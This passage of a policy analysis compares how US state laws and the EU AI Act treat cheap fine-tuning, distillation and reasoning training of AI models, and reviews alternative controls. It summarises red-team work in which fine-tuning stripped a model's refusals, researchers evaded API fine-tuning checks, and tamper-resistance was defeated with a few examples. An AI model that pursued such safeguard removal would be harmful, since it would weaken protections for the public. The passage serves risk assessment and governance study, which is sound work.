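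The stakes are fairly low for a small group. Even on the broader reading, it would only have to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers in California and in the engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, an earlier text of the bill.

Counting only a person's own compute also leaves a gap for large modifications. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another adds 4 × 10²⁵ at a cost of about $45 million. The resulting model has had 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training and is a frontier model. But neither company used 10²⁶ FLOP itself, so the model appears to have no frontier developer under the Californian and New York definitions. Under the EU's one-third criterion, the second company would be the provider, since it used half as much compute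 as the original. The broader reading of Illinois's definition would also cover the second company, but it would cover the hobbyist too.

### Two earlier designs

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed, set a separate threshold for modified models. The bill mainly applied to "covered models", trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a model also counted if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* adds that the fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million.

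For a model trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP, this threshold is 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the EU's one third. But the threshold doesn't scale with the original compute, so for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP it would be only 6 per cent.

At $2 an hour, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $34 million, so the compute limit would have decided nearly every case. The cost limit would have mattered only if the same computing power cost less than about 60 cents an hour. It would then have exempted fine-tuning that exceeded the compute limit but had become cheap.

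SB 1047 also covered modifications below its compute threshold. Under the July 2024 version, a copy modified this way remained a "derivative" of the covered model, and the restrictions on release applied to derivatives too (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The bill therefore covered cheap modification without making the modifier a developer, but it left the original developer exposed to legal risk from what others did with its model.

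The bill was less clear about reinforcement learning. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". New mathematics problems are data, but the model itself generates most of the text used in reinforcement learning. If a court had decided that reinforcement learning wasn't fine-tuning, the July version would have treated the modified model as a derivative regardless of how much compute the training used, because it classed copies with other kinds of post-training as derivatives.

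New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025). The version it passed in June 2025 defined two kinds of frontier model. One was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The other was a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

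That sum would buy about 2.5 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, 17 times what DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning training. The most expensive distillation run in the early results from 2025 probably cost no more than about $11,000. A distilled model also counted only if its teacher was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the clause would not have covered models distilled from R1, however much they cost to train.

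The bill defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces fits the first part of this definition. Reinforcement learning with a checking program doesn't, because it has no teacher. On-policy distillation is harder to classify, since the teacher only scores the student's output.

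The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March, counted any distillation of a frontier model, whatever its cost, as another frontier model. A later version added the $5 million floor. Both versions placed their main duties on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so the clause was never likely to reach an independent group with a small budget. It mainly covered companies that had trained a very large model and then released a smaller one distilled from it, and the later floor exempted their cheap distillations.

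The 2026 amendment removed the clause by replacing the whole article with a new one that doesn't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment also replaced the spending test for large developers with the revenue test that California uses. The current definitions in all three states count the compute used to train the model itself and don't mention the compute of a teacher model.

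### A $5,000 run under each definition

Suppose a group spends $5,000 on reinforcement learning for an open-weight model that originally took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At $2 an hour, that buys 2,500 H100-hours, or about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation.

(3 × 10²⁴) + (4.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 3.0045 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The result is about 3 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the model isn't a frontier model in any of the three states, and the group's revenue is irrelevant.

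The group then uses the same amount of compute to modify an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This barely changes the total, which was already above the threshold. The group's own compute is about 22,000 times too small to make it a frontier developer in California or New York.

| Rule | Result for the 3 × 10²⁴ model | Result for the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model | Would revenue above $500 million change the second result? |
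|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, but the group isn't its frontier developer | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, but the group isn't its frontier developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model; the group probably isn't its frontier developer | Only on the broader reading |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Derivative of the original | No |
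| RAISE, June 2025 text (repealed) | Not covered | The group isn't a large developer | No, the test was compute spending |
| EU one-third criterion | 0.45% of the threshold | 0.01% of the threshold | No |

In California and New York, revenue matters only after someone has passed the compute test. A bank with billions in revenue could spend $5,000 on further training of the larger model and have no duties under either law. On the broader reading of Illinois's definition, the same training run would make the bank a large frontier developer, which must register, publish a framework and undergo annual audits.

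The answer could also change if the group already counts as a frontier developer because of another model. The duty to publish a transparency report applies when "a frontier developer" releases a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, and the wording doesn't clearly require the existing model to be the developer's own. There is no minimum amount of compute for such a company, so a $5,000 run could trigger a new report if it changed the model substantially. Large frontier developers have to explain in their frameworks how they judge whether a change to their own models is substantial. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, a model that its original provider trains further still counts as the same model.

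### Fixed and relative lines

A small modifier can easily apply a fixed threshold on its own compute. The group in the example can tell from its rental bill alone that it is nowhere near 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU criterion, it would also need to know the original model's compute or else use the much lower substitute threshold.

The disadvantage is that a fixed threshold can miss modifications that are large by ordinary standards. The state threshold is about 1,800 times the EU threshold for the small model that VibeThinker-1.5B was built on. VibeThinker's developers could have repeated their training thousands of times without reaching the state threshold.

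Even Composer 2, which probably met the EU criterion, is unlikely to have reached the state threshold. If Cursor's public estimate is right, the finished model's total compute would have reached 10²⁶ only if its base had been trained on about 130 trillion tokens, roughly seven times the 18 trillion in the Commission's example. Cursor's own share of the compute would have reached the threshold only if the base had been trained on about 170 trillion.

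More original models will exceed the threshold as developers use more compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If some of those have public weights, the situation in the second half of the worked example will become common. Thousands of people could then own modified frontier models, and almost none of them would count as frontier developers under California and New York law.

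## Could a test of changed behaviour replace the compute threshold?

The European Commission's guidelines use compute to estimate whether a modification significantly changed a model. A regulator could instead test the model before and after. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Joint Research Centre says this was one of six studies by outside experts that informed the guidelines. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

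Pacchiardi and colleagues' main example is a provider that updates its own model. Orrick notes that the draft guidelines also treated such an update as a possible new model, but the final version doesn't. Their measures would also work for downstream modifiers. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments, and they propose no threshold because they think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

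### Comparing capability profiles

The method they prefer gives each model a capability profile, with a score for how demanding a task it can handle in each of four areas. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) chose the areas in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a companion study on which models count as general-purpose. They began with 14 abilities, drawn partly from theories of human intelligence, and cut the list to four to reduce the work for developers. The four are attention and search, comprehension and expression, abstraction and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each test question has labels for how much of each ability it demands, and a model's score for an ability depends on the share of questions it gets right at each level of demand.

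Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two ways to turn a pair of profiles into one number. One adds up the changes, and the other takes only the largest:

d_sum = Σᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

d_max = maxᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's level in area i and Cₐ,ᵢ the altered model's level. The choice matters a lot for reasoning training. Suppose that levels run from 0 to 5, and compare a run that improves mathematics with one that improves everything a little:

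| Change in level | Attention | Comprehension | Abstraction | Quantitative | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics run | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Broad run | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Only the broad run would count as producing a new model if the limit were 1 on the sum of the changes, while only the mathematics run would if the limit were 0.5 on the largest change.

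Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the sum, partly because it accumulates over successive modifications. If one modifier raises the quantitative level by 0.4 and the next by another 0.4, the total is 0.8. That would help with chains of modifiers, which the guidelines don't address. But the sum accumulates only if the changes affect different abilities or go in the same direction, since a modifier who undoes an earlier change lowers the total.

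The sum also counts losses the same as gains, so someone who makes a model worse at everything by compressing it to fit on a laptop could become the provider of a new model. And measurement errors never cancel, because every difference counts as positive. If each of the four differences has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, two identical models will appear to be 0.32 apart on average.

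### Comparing individual answers

The other direct measure compares how the two models answer the same multiple-choice questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest chance-adjusted probability agreement (CAPA), which other researchers introduced in 2025:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The tester calculates the observed agreement, c_obs, by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance.

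Suppose the original and modified models each answer 100 questions with four options, and each chosen answer is counted as having a probability of 1. The original gets 50 right, the modified version gets 60 right, and they choose the same option 80 times. Then c_exp is 0.5 × 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.37, and κ is (0.8 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.68. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so a regulator would treat the modified model as new if κ fell below some limit.

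When the score is calculated from full probabilities, even an exact copy can score far below 1. If a model gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the three wrong ones on every question, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.52, so the model scores 0 against itself. A regulator would therefore have to compare the modified model's score against the original with the original's score against itself.

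Comparing profiles and comparing answers can also give different measures of how much a model has changed. Two models with the same profile may get different questions right. A modified model may also answer exactly as before up to some level of difficulty and then do much better on the next level, which raises its profile while most answers stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues would use CAPA to look for changes in one field and profiles to look for broader changes. They favour profiles for the AI Act because the Act defines general-purpose models by their range, and comparing answers across that whole range would take an impractical number of tests.

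CAPA is also a poor fit for AIME, which has no answer options. A variant exists for open answers, but its inventors hadn't tested it.

### Predicting the change from the training

Because testing takes work, the study also considers proxies, which are facts about the modification that might predict its effect. These include compute, cost, the amount and variety of data, how many weights changed and how far they moved, and, for distillation, the features of the teacher model.

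Pacchiardi and colleagues would test these proxies experimentally before relying on any of them. They propose systematically varying the settings of one training method on several models and measuring how the models' profiles change. If a proxy predicts the change well enough, a regulator can translate a limit on behaviour into a limit on that proxy. Their example is compressing three older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. Because there are too many training methods to study them all, they would start with the most popular, including distillation and fine-tuning with LoRA.

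Compute is probably a poor guide to how much training changes a model's behaviour. In LIMO, training on 817 good solutions greatly improved a model, while training on 100,000 conventional ones made it worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that adding a skill is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of training could produce a small gain or a large loss.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another of the six studies, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend using compute for a different purpose, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. They agree that it doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task. In one of their examples, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 per cent on elementary mathematics problems with extra compute equal to about 2 per cent of its original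 training compute, which is 6 per cent of the one-third threshold.

Erben and colleagues don't settle when a modified model becomes a new one. But they say compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with post-training that takes little compute. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help, because regulators would have to deal with far more models and still couldn't tell which were at the frontier.

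They saw no sign of this in 2025. But they looked at growth in training compute for notable models, which reveals little about people who modify public ones. They also put R1's post-training at about 20 per cent of its total compute, while DeepSeek's own chip-hour figures give about 5 per cent, so reasoning training already took a smaller share of compute than they assumed. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also expects distillation and fine-tuning to make compute a poor proxy for risk, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list both among the loopholes in compute thresholds.

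### A 15-point gain on AIME

Suppose a cheap training run raises a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 29 to 44 and hardly changes its other abilities. A regulator would first have to establish both that the model had improved at AIME problems and that its other abilities had hardly changed.

One source of error is the randomness in each answer, which gives a single AIME run a standard deviation of about 6 points. Another is the choice of questions. The model may have improved on these 30 by more than it would on 30 others. Together they give a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly

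1.96 · √((s² + 2v/k) / n)

where n is the number of questions and k the number of answers each model gives to each question. The variance of a single answer, v, is about 0.11 if a run of 30 questions has a standard deviation of 6 points. The last quantity, s, is how much the true gain varies from question to question. The table assumes 0.3, or 30 points.

| Answers per question from each model | Margin for these 30 questions | Margin for similar questions in general | Questions needed for a general margin of ±3 |
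|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±17 | ±20 | About 1,300 |
| 4 | ±8 | ±14 | About 610 |
| 16 | ±4 | ±12 | About 440 |

A 15-point gain could be noise if the model answers each question only once. If it answers each question four times, the model has clearly improved on these 30 questions, but there is only just enough evidence that it has improved at contest mathematics in general.

Showing that the other abilities hardly changed is harder. With one answer per question, a tester would need about 1,300 questions in each area to rule out changes of more than about 3 points. That is more than 40 years' worth of AIME questions. Adding questions takes fewer answers in total than repeating the same ones. Asking both models 1,300 questions once takes 2,600 answers, while asking them 440 questions 16 times each takes about 14,000.

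If the gain is real, the model solves 50% more problems than before, which is a significant change in mathematical capability by any ordinary standard. Its generality hasn't changed, because it can do the same range of tasks. The guidelines list generality, capabilities and systemic risk as alternatives, so a change in capabilities alone could be enough under their wording.

The profile method would probably give a different answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues say it suits regulators who don't want to count a model as new when it has only become better at a few specific tasks. In practice, this would merge the capability test into the generality test. A gain concentrated at one level of difficulty could still raise the quantitative level noticeably, which might change the result.

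The result would also depend on which test the regulator used. Open-RS3 improved a lot on one mathematics test, AIME 2024, but hardly at all on another, MATH500, so two regulators using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### What a behavioural test would catch and miss

The main advantage of a behavioural test is that it measures changes in the model's behaviour, which the law is meant to address. A test that gave any weight to mathematics would detect VibeThinker-1.5B's gain, even though the compute used to train it was well below the one-third criterion. The test would also not flag a company that used half of the original compute to train a model on more text of the same kind, if the model barely changed.

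But the result depends heavily on which model counts as the original. Comparing INTELLECT-3 with the base model it started from would show a very large change, because base models don't reliably answer questions. INTELLECT-3 scored only about 6 points higher on AIME 2024 than Z.ai's own finished version of that base model. The second comparison is more useful for judging what the modifier added to the abilities already available to the public.

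Testers must also keep everything except the weights the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count better prompts, tools or ways of generating answers (such as s1's budget forcing) as changes to the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) similarly define the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and count the remaining components as part of the system. They found that existing rules leave this boundary unclear, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a modification.

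Testing can cost more than a cheap training run. Wang and colleagues spent $8 training their model and $1 testing it, on six tests with at least 560 questions in total. At that rate, asking both models 1,300 questions in each of four areas would cost up to $19. The computing is affordable, but somebody has to write and label thousands of suitable questions, keep them out of training data and replace them as models improve. Burden and colleagues designed their method to stay relevant for only about two years.

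For an ordinary model, the test might also be more work than the duties it triggers. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes those duties as manageable and points out that modifiers usually need the documentation for other purposes, so a modifier might reasonably skip the test and write the documents. The case for testing is stronger when the original is a systemic-risk model, because the duties are heavier and the modification could do more harm.

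But the timing is a problem for those models. A modifier can predict compute before training, and so notify the Commission by then, whereas nobody can measure a model's new behaviour until the model exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon. This matters less for ordinary models, since the duties begin only at release.

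The most serious weakness is that a test detects only changes in what it measures. A modifier could train a model on a narrow, dangerous skill without changing any of the four levels much. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests while leaving its abilities intact. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this to future work.

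### Joint testing and a register

Hacker and Holweg's December 2025 article, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, proposes keeping the compute threshold and adding a second test. They worked from the Commission's consultation draft. The modifier would do "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom the change could harm and how. Someone who used less than a third of the original compute would still become a provider if the review found a major new risk, for example because the training data was full of hate speech. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would normally pass.

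This takes less work than measuring a full profile, and it focuses on the particular modification. But it relies on the modifier to foresee the effects. Hacker and Holweg themselves cite evidence that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and a review on paper may miss those changes.

Their treatment of distillation could have a much larger effect on cheap reasoning training. They argue that distillation generally creates a new model and makes whoever does it a provider, because the student may behave differently from its teacher and because distillation involves a large new training run. Taken literally, this would cover anyone who spent $14 repeating s1. But fine-tuning a released model on 1,000 traces isn't a large training run, so they probably didn't have such cases in mind.

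They also recommend joint testing, which means running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If a car insurance chatbot discriminates against some customers, the original provider is responsible when the original model does too, and the modifier is responsible when it doesn't. Joint testing needs no agreed limit on how much a model may change, because it traces a particular fault. It is also easy with open-weight models, since the modifier already has the original.

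Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models to preserve the evidence. New legislation could add a presumption of fault against providers who don't deposit their models. Providers could rebut it by showing that the original model doesn't produce the harmful output. A second voluntary register would record the main features of modified models. Modifiers with something to hide would presumably stay out of it, but even an incomplete register could help to set a threshold. It could supply some of the data that Pacchiardi and colleagues lacked on how many modified models each possible limit would catch.

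The AI Act already provides for benchmarks, alongside compute, in identifying systemic-risk models, but the Commission's guidelines set none for modifiers.

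## Could duties on original developers, hosts or compute suppliers do what the threshold does not?

A compute threshold and a behavioural test both put the work on the modifier, whom a regulator may never hear about. Original developers, model-hosting websites and companies that rent out chips are fewer than modifiers and easier to find. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares regulating modifiers directly, putting duties on the original developer, and relying on guidance and liability.

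### Three approaches to modifiers

Regulating modifiers directly would let a regulator act against a risky modification itself, and well-meaning modifiers would know what the law requires of them. Even a light duty such as registration would let regulators see who is modifying which models. The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. The paper cites a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance costs would fall most heavily on small groups, and some modifiers would ignore the rules because they expected no enforcement. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge the risk, although those who have the weights are better placed to do so than those who fine-tune through a developer's servers.

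Original developers are usually large companies that can afford to assess risks. A law could require them to test how modification might make a model more dangerous, monitor fine-tuning, vet customers, use the licence to forbid some changes, and leave a safety margin for later improvements. Several companies already do some of this. But the regulator would have no power over the modifier who raised the risk, and a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the company itself is not allowed to do. A developer worried about penalties might also forbid modification altogether.

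*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* concedes that many of these duties are impractical for open models. Monitoring and vetting require a server that the developer controls. A licence can forbid a change, but nobody can check private copies for it. Testing and safety margins remain practical because the developer applies them before releasing the model.

The least demanding approach is for governments to add no new regulation, but publish voluntary guidance and clarify tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. This keeps the rules short and can cover risks that nobody foresaw. But guidance works only if people choose to follow it, and a victim who sues has to prove both carelessness and a causal link to the model. The paper finds verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because that link is so hard to prove.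 The scarcity makes direct regulation look less urgent, but the difficulty of proving the link would also make lawsuits a weak deterrent.

The paper recommends guidance in any case, and duties on original developers once governments regulate them at all. It would place duties directly on modifiers only if these measures prove insufficient, and only when the model they modify is already regulated. These modifiers would have to register if they had knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. They would then have to either show that the risk was acceptable or reduce it.

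Under this proposal, a $14 training run could trigger duties if it made a regulated model much better at virology. But modifiers would have to recognise the risk and report themselves, and a regulator would be no more likely to notice the run than it is now.

### Doing the dangerous training first

A developer can also fine-tune its own model as a capable outsider might, measure what the result can do, and release the original weights only if the fine-tuned version stays below a set limit. This doesn't require anyone to detect modifiers' own training runs. The test should imitate the strongest realistic modifier because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

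OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight reasoning models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers used a near-final version of the larger model and assumed an attacker who has machine learning expertise and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than three times the published cost of R1's reasoning training and about 70,000 times the cost of fine-tuning s1.

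The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and computer security. For biology, they let it browse the web during training and used expert questions along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For computer security, they used 264 contest puzzles in which the player must break into a program or file.

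They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 tests whether an attacker would gain anything over tricking an existing closed model into helping, so for biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. The open models show what was already available to download.

The training improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, its score rose from almost zero to above the human expert baseline. It still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill the researchers had targeted. It scored one point higher than o3 on one internal biology test and lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points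 ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

In computer security, the training made little difference. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Distillation, in which the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, didn't improve performance either. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

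Wallace and colleagues plausibly attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning OpenAI had already done on gpt-oss. Most of the model's remaining failures were general ones, such as wasting time or giving up too early. The large improvements from s1, LIMO and VibeThinker-1.5B came from models with little or no prior reasoning training. A developer that does this training thoroughly before release probably leaves less for cheap runs to add, though it also releases a more capable model.

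According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance open models in biology, and found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests.

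This is good evidence that cheap runs couldn't have made gpt-oss highly dangerous with the methods of mid-2025. The budget was large, and OpenAI used its best training software. But the company was judging a model it wanted to release. Most of the biology tests measured harmless skills related to dangerous ones, and the training data covered only some of the skills an attacker might want. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more advanced than it was.

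Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, releasing it in stages. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, report that selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered access through an API (a service that runs the model on the company's own servers) and published the weights last. Staged release gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights, but it doesn't replace fine-tuning the model to test what it could become. Tse and colleagues don't report such a test for GLM-5.3.

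### How large a margin?

Suppose a developer won't release a model that could score more than 60 on some test of dangerous ability. Its maliciously fine-tuned version scores 48. The measurement could be off by 4 points, and the developer expects better training methods to add 10:

48 + 4 + 10 = 62

The developer should therefore keep the weights private, even though the version it tested was 12 points below the limit.

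The 10 points are the hardest part to estimate. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites work from 2023 by Tom Davidson and colleagues, who expressed improvements made after pre-training as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques they studied were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A developer could therefore estimate what its own model might become by looking at a model trained with five or twenty times as much compute. The estimate would be rough, because Davidson and colleagues measured gains on particular benchmarks and included techniques such as better prompts and tools.

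Developers also can't withdraw public weights once people have copied them, so the margin has to cover every future training method for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A company that keeps a model on its own servers needs a margin that lasts only until the next test, because it can withdraw the model if the result is bad.

In practice, developers limit this problem by asking how much a release adds to what is already public. An old model matters less once better ones are available. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps. For example, if the limit is 60, the best open model scores 40, and each new one adds 3 points, every release looks minor, but the seventh reaches 61. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

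### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their safety duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act.

Companies that sign the chapter commit to doing a full risk assessment before release and going ahead only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for capabilities the tests failed to bring out. Safeguards must also withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to distribute the model. This is much harder when the weights are public. The Code's examples of suitable measures include withholding the weights at first.

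The company also has to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument for safety. A much stronger teacher model might be one such condition. If one appeared, a company could restrict access to a closed model. The Code also lists withdrawal and recall, which would have little effect on open weights.

These commitments cover modification that takes little compute better than the one-third criterion does, because they are based on what a modified model could do. But they apply only to systemic-risk models. By the 6·P·D formula, Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, if it trained the model on 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the same formula. Both figures are below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.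 Unless the Commission designates such a model individually, these rules don't require anyone to test how dangerous fine-tuning could make it.

### What the developer can't test

Before releasing a model, a developer can only test it with the training methods and teacher models that exist at the time. Thinking Machines Lab published its work on on-policy distillation almost three months after OpenAI released gpt-oss. VibeThinker-1.5B scored more than 70 points higher on AIME 2024 than its base model, which Alibaba had released the year before. Few safety margins would have been wide enough to cover that gain, although a high AIME score isn't itself dangerous.

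The developer also has to guess which skills matter, and a modifier may train the model in a field that nobody tested. OpenAI, for example, tested biology and computer security but left out self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it thought the model was far from a dangerous level.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever training methods change materially. Testing a model that is already public can warn people who have to defend against misuse, but it can't reverse the release.

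### Who could notice a run of a few GPU-hours?

Other controls could operate during training or afterwards. They differ in what they allow anyone to see:

| Point of control | What the controller can see | Would a run of a few GPU-hours be noticeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that resist harmful fine-tuning | Nothing | No, but resistance works without detection |
| Fine-tuning only through an API | The data, the compute and the resulting model | Yes |
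| Limits on distillation from closed models | Requests to the teacher | Only the requests, and only if they stand out |
| Model-hosting sites | Published models | Only if the modifier uploads the result |
| Compute suppliers | The customer and the chip-hours | The rental would be visible, but not its purpose |

Developers can make a model more resistant to learning dangerous skills by removing hazardous material from its pre-training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports an experiment in which this made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biology as methods applied after pre-training did. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have defeated leading methods of the latter kind by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. OpenAI tried a milder version of filtering for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of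 text from several biology datasets, and found no substantial effect.

Resistance of this kind wouldn't stop anyone from improving a model's reasoning, and most developers wouldn't want it to. It could still make the improvement less dangerous, because reasoning training teaches a model few new facts. But a user can put the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it, and a model that reasons better will make better use of it.

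If a company offers fine-tuning only through its API, it can inspect the examples and test the resulting model, however short the run. These checks can fail. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions and evaded the checks on their data. A dataset of mathematics problems would give the company no reason for suspicion. The company has this control only while the weights stay private, so it is an alternative to open release rather than a way to make open release safer.

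Companies with closed models can also make distillation harder by limiting requests or by hiding the reasoning traces, which would leave a student model only final answers to imitate. A company might notice someone sending it the 59,029 questions behind s1 but would be much less likely to notice LIMO's 817.

Modifiers can use published traces, open-weight teachers or reinforcement learning instead, so these limits mainly keep them from learning from the newest and strongest teachers. That could still matter, because testers can't anticipate better teachers when they run a worst-case test. But hiding traces also makes a model harder for outsiders to study. The European Commission addresses this in its Code by asking providers to give independent evaluators access to the traces.

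Tse and colleagues consider hosting sites one of the main controls left after an open release. A site could verify who uploads a model, require information about its origin, or remove it. It could also test uploads. Wang and colleagues spent about $1 testing their small model on mathematics and science, so running the same tests on 900,000 models of that size would cost around $900,000. Testing larger models or testing for dangerous skills would cost much more.

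Hosts can also help trace modified models. Tse and colleagues describe techniques that infer a model's base from its weights, though a determined modifier can defeat them. Such a technique could have identified the base of Composer 2 if Cursor had published the weights. However, restrictions in the original licence often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

A host learns nothing about a model that stays private. Modifiers who use LoRA can also share their work without a host, because an add-on with 0.5 per cent as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 70 megabytes, small enough to send directly to anyone who has the base model. Duties on hosts would therefore mostly affect people who want others to find their work, including the research groups behind most of the cheap runs.

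Compute suppliers know who rents their chips and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer does with them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* mentions an EU law that requires sellers of chemicals that can be used to make explosives to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. That approach works best when a dangerous purchase looks unusual. But the s1 run took about 7 H100-hours, and a supplier that reported every rental of that size would report a large share of its ordinary customers. Some modifiers, like the group that trained a search model on four gaming graphics cards, don't rent chips.

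Customer checks are more useful for large runs. Exceeding the one-third threshold for a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 650,000 H100-hours, which any supplier would notice. Suppliers could therefore help the AI Office find modifiers who underestimate their compute or fail to report it. That would make the existing threshold easier to enforce, but would not extend it to training that uses little compute.

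### Costs for open release

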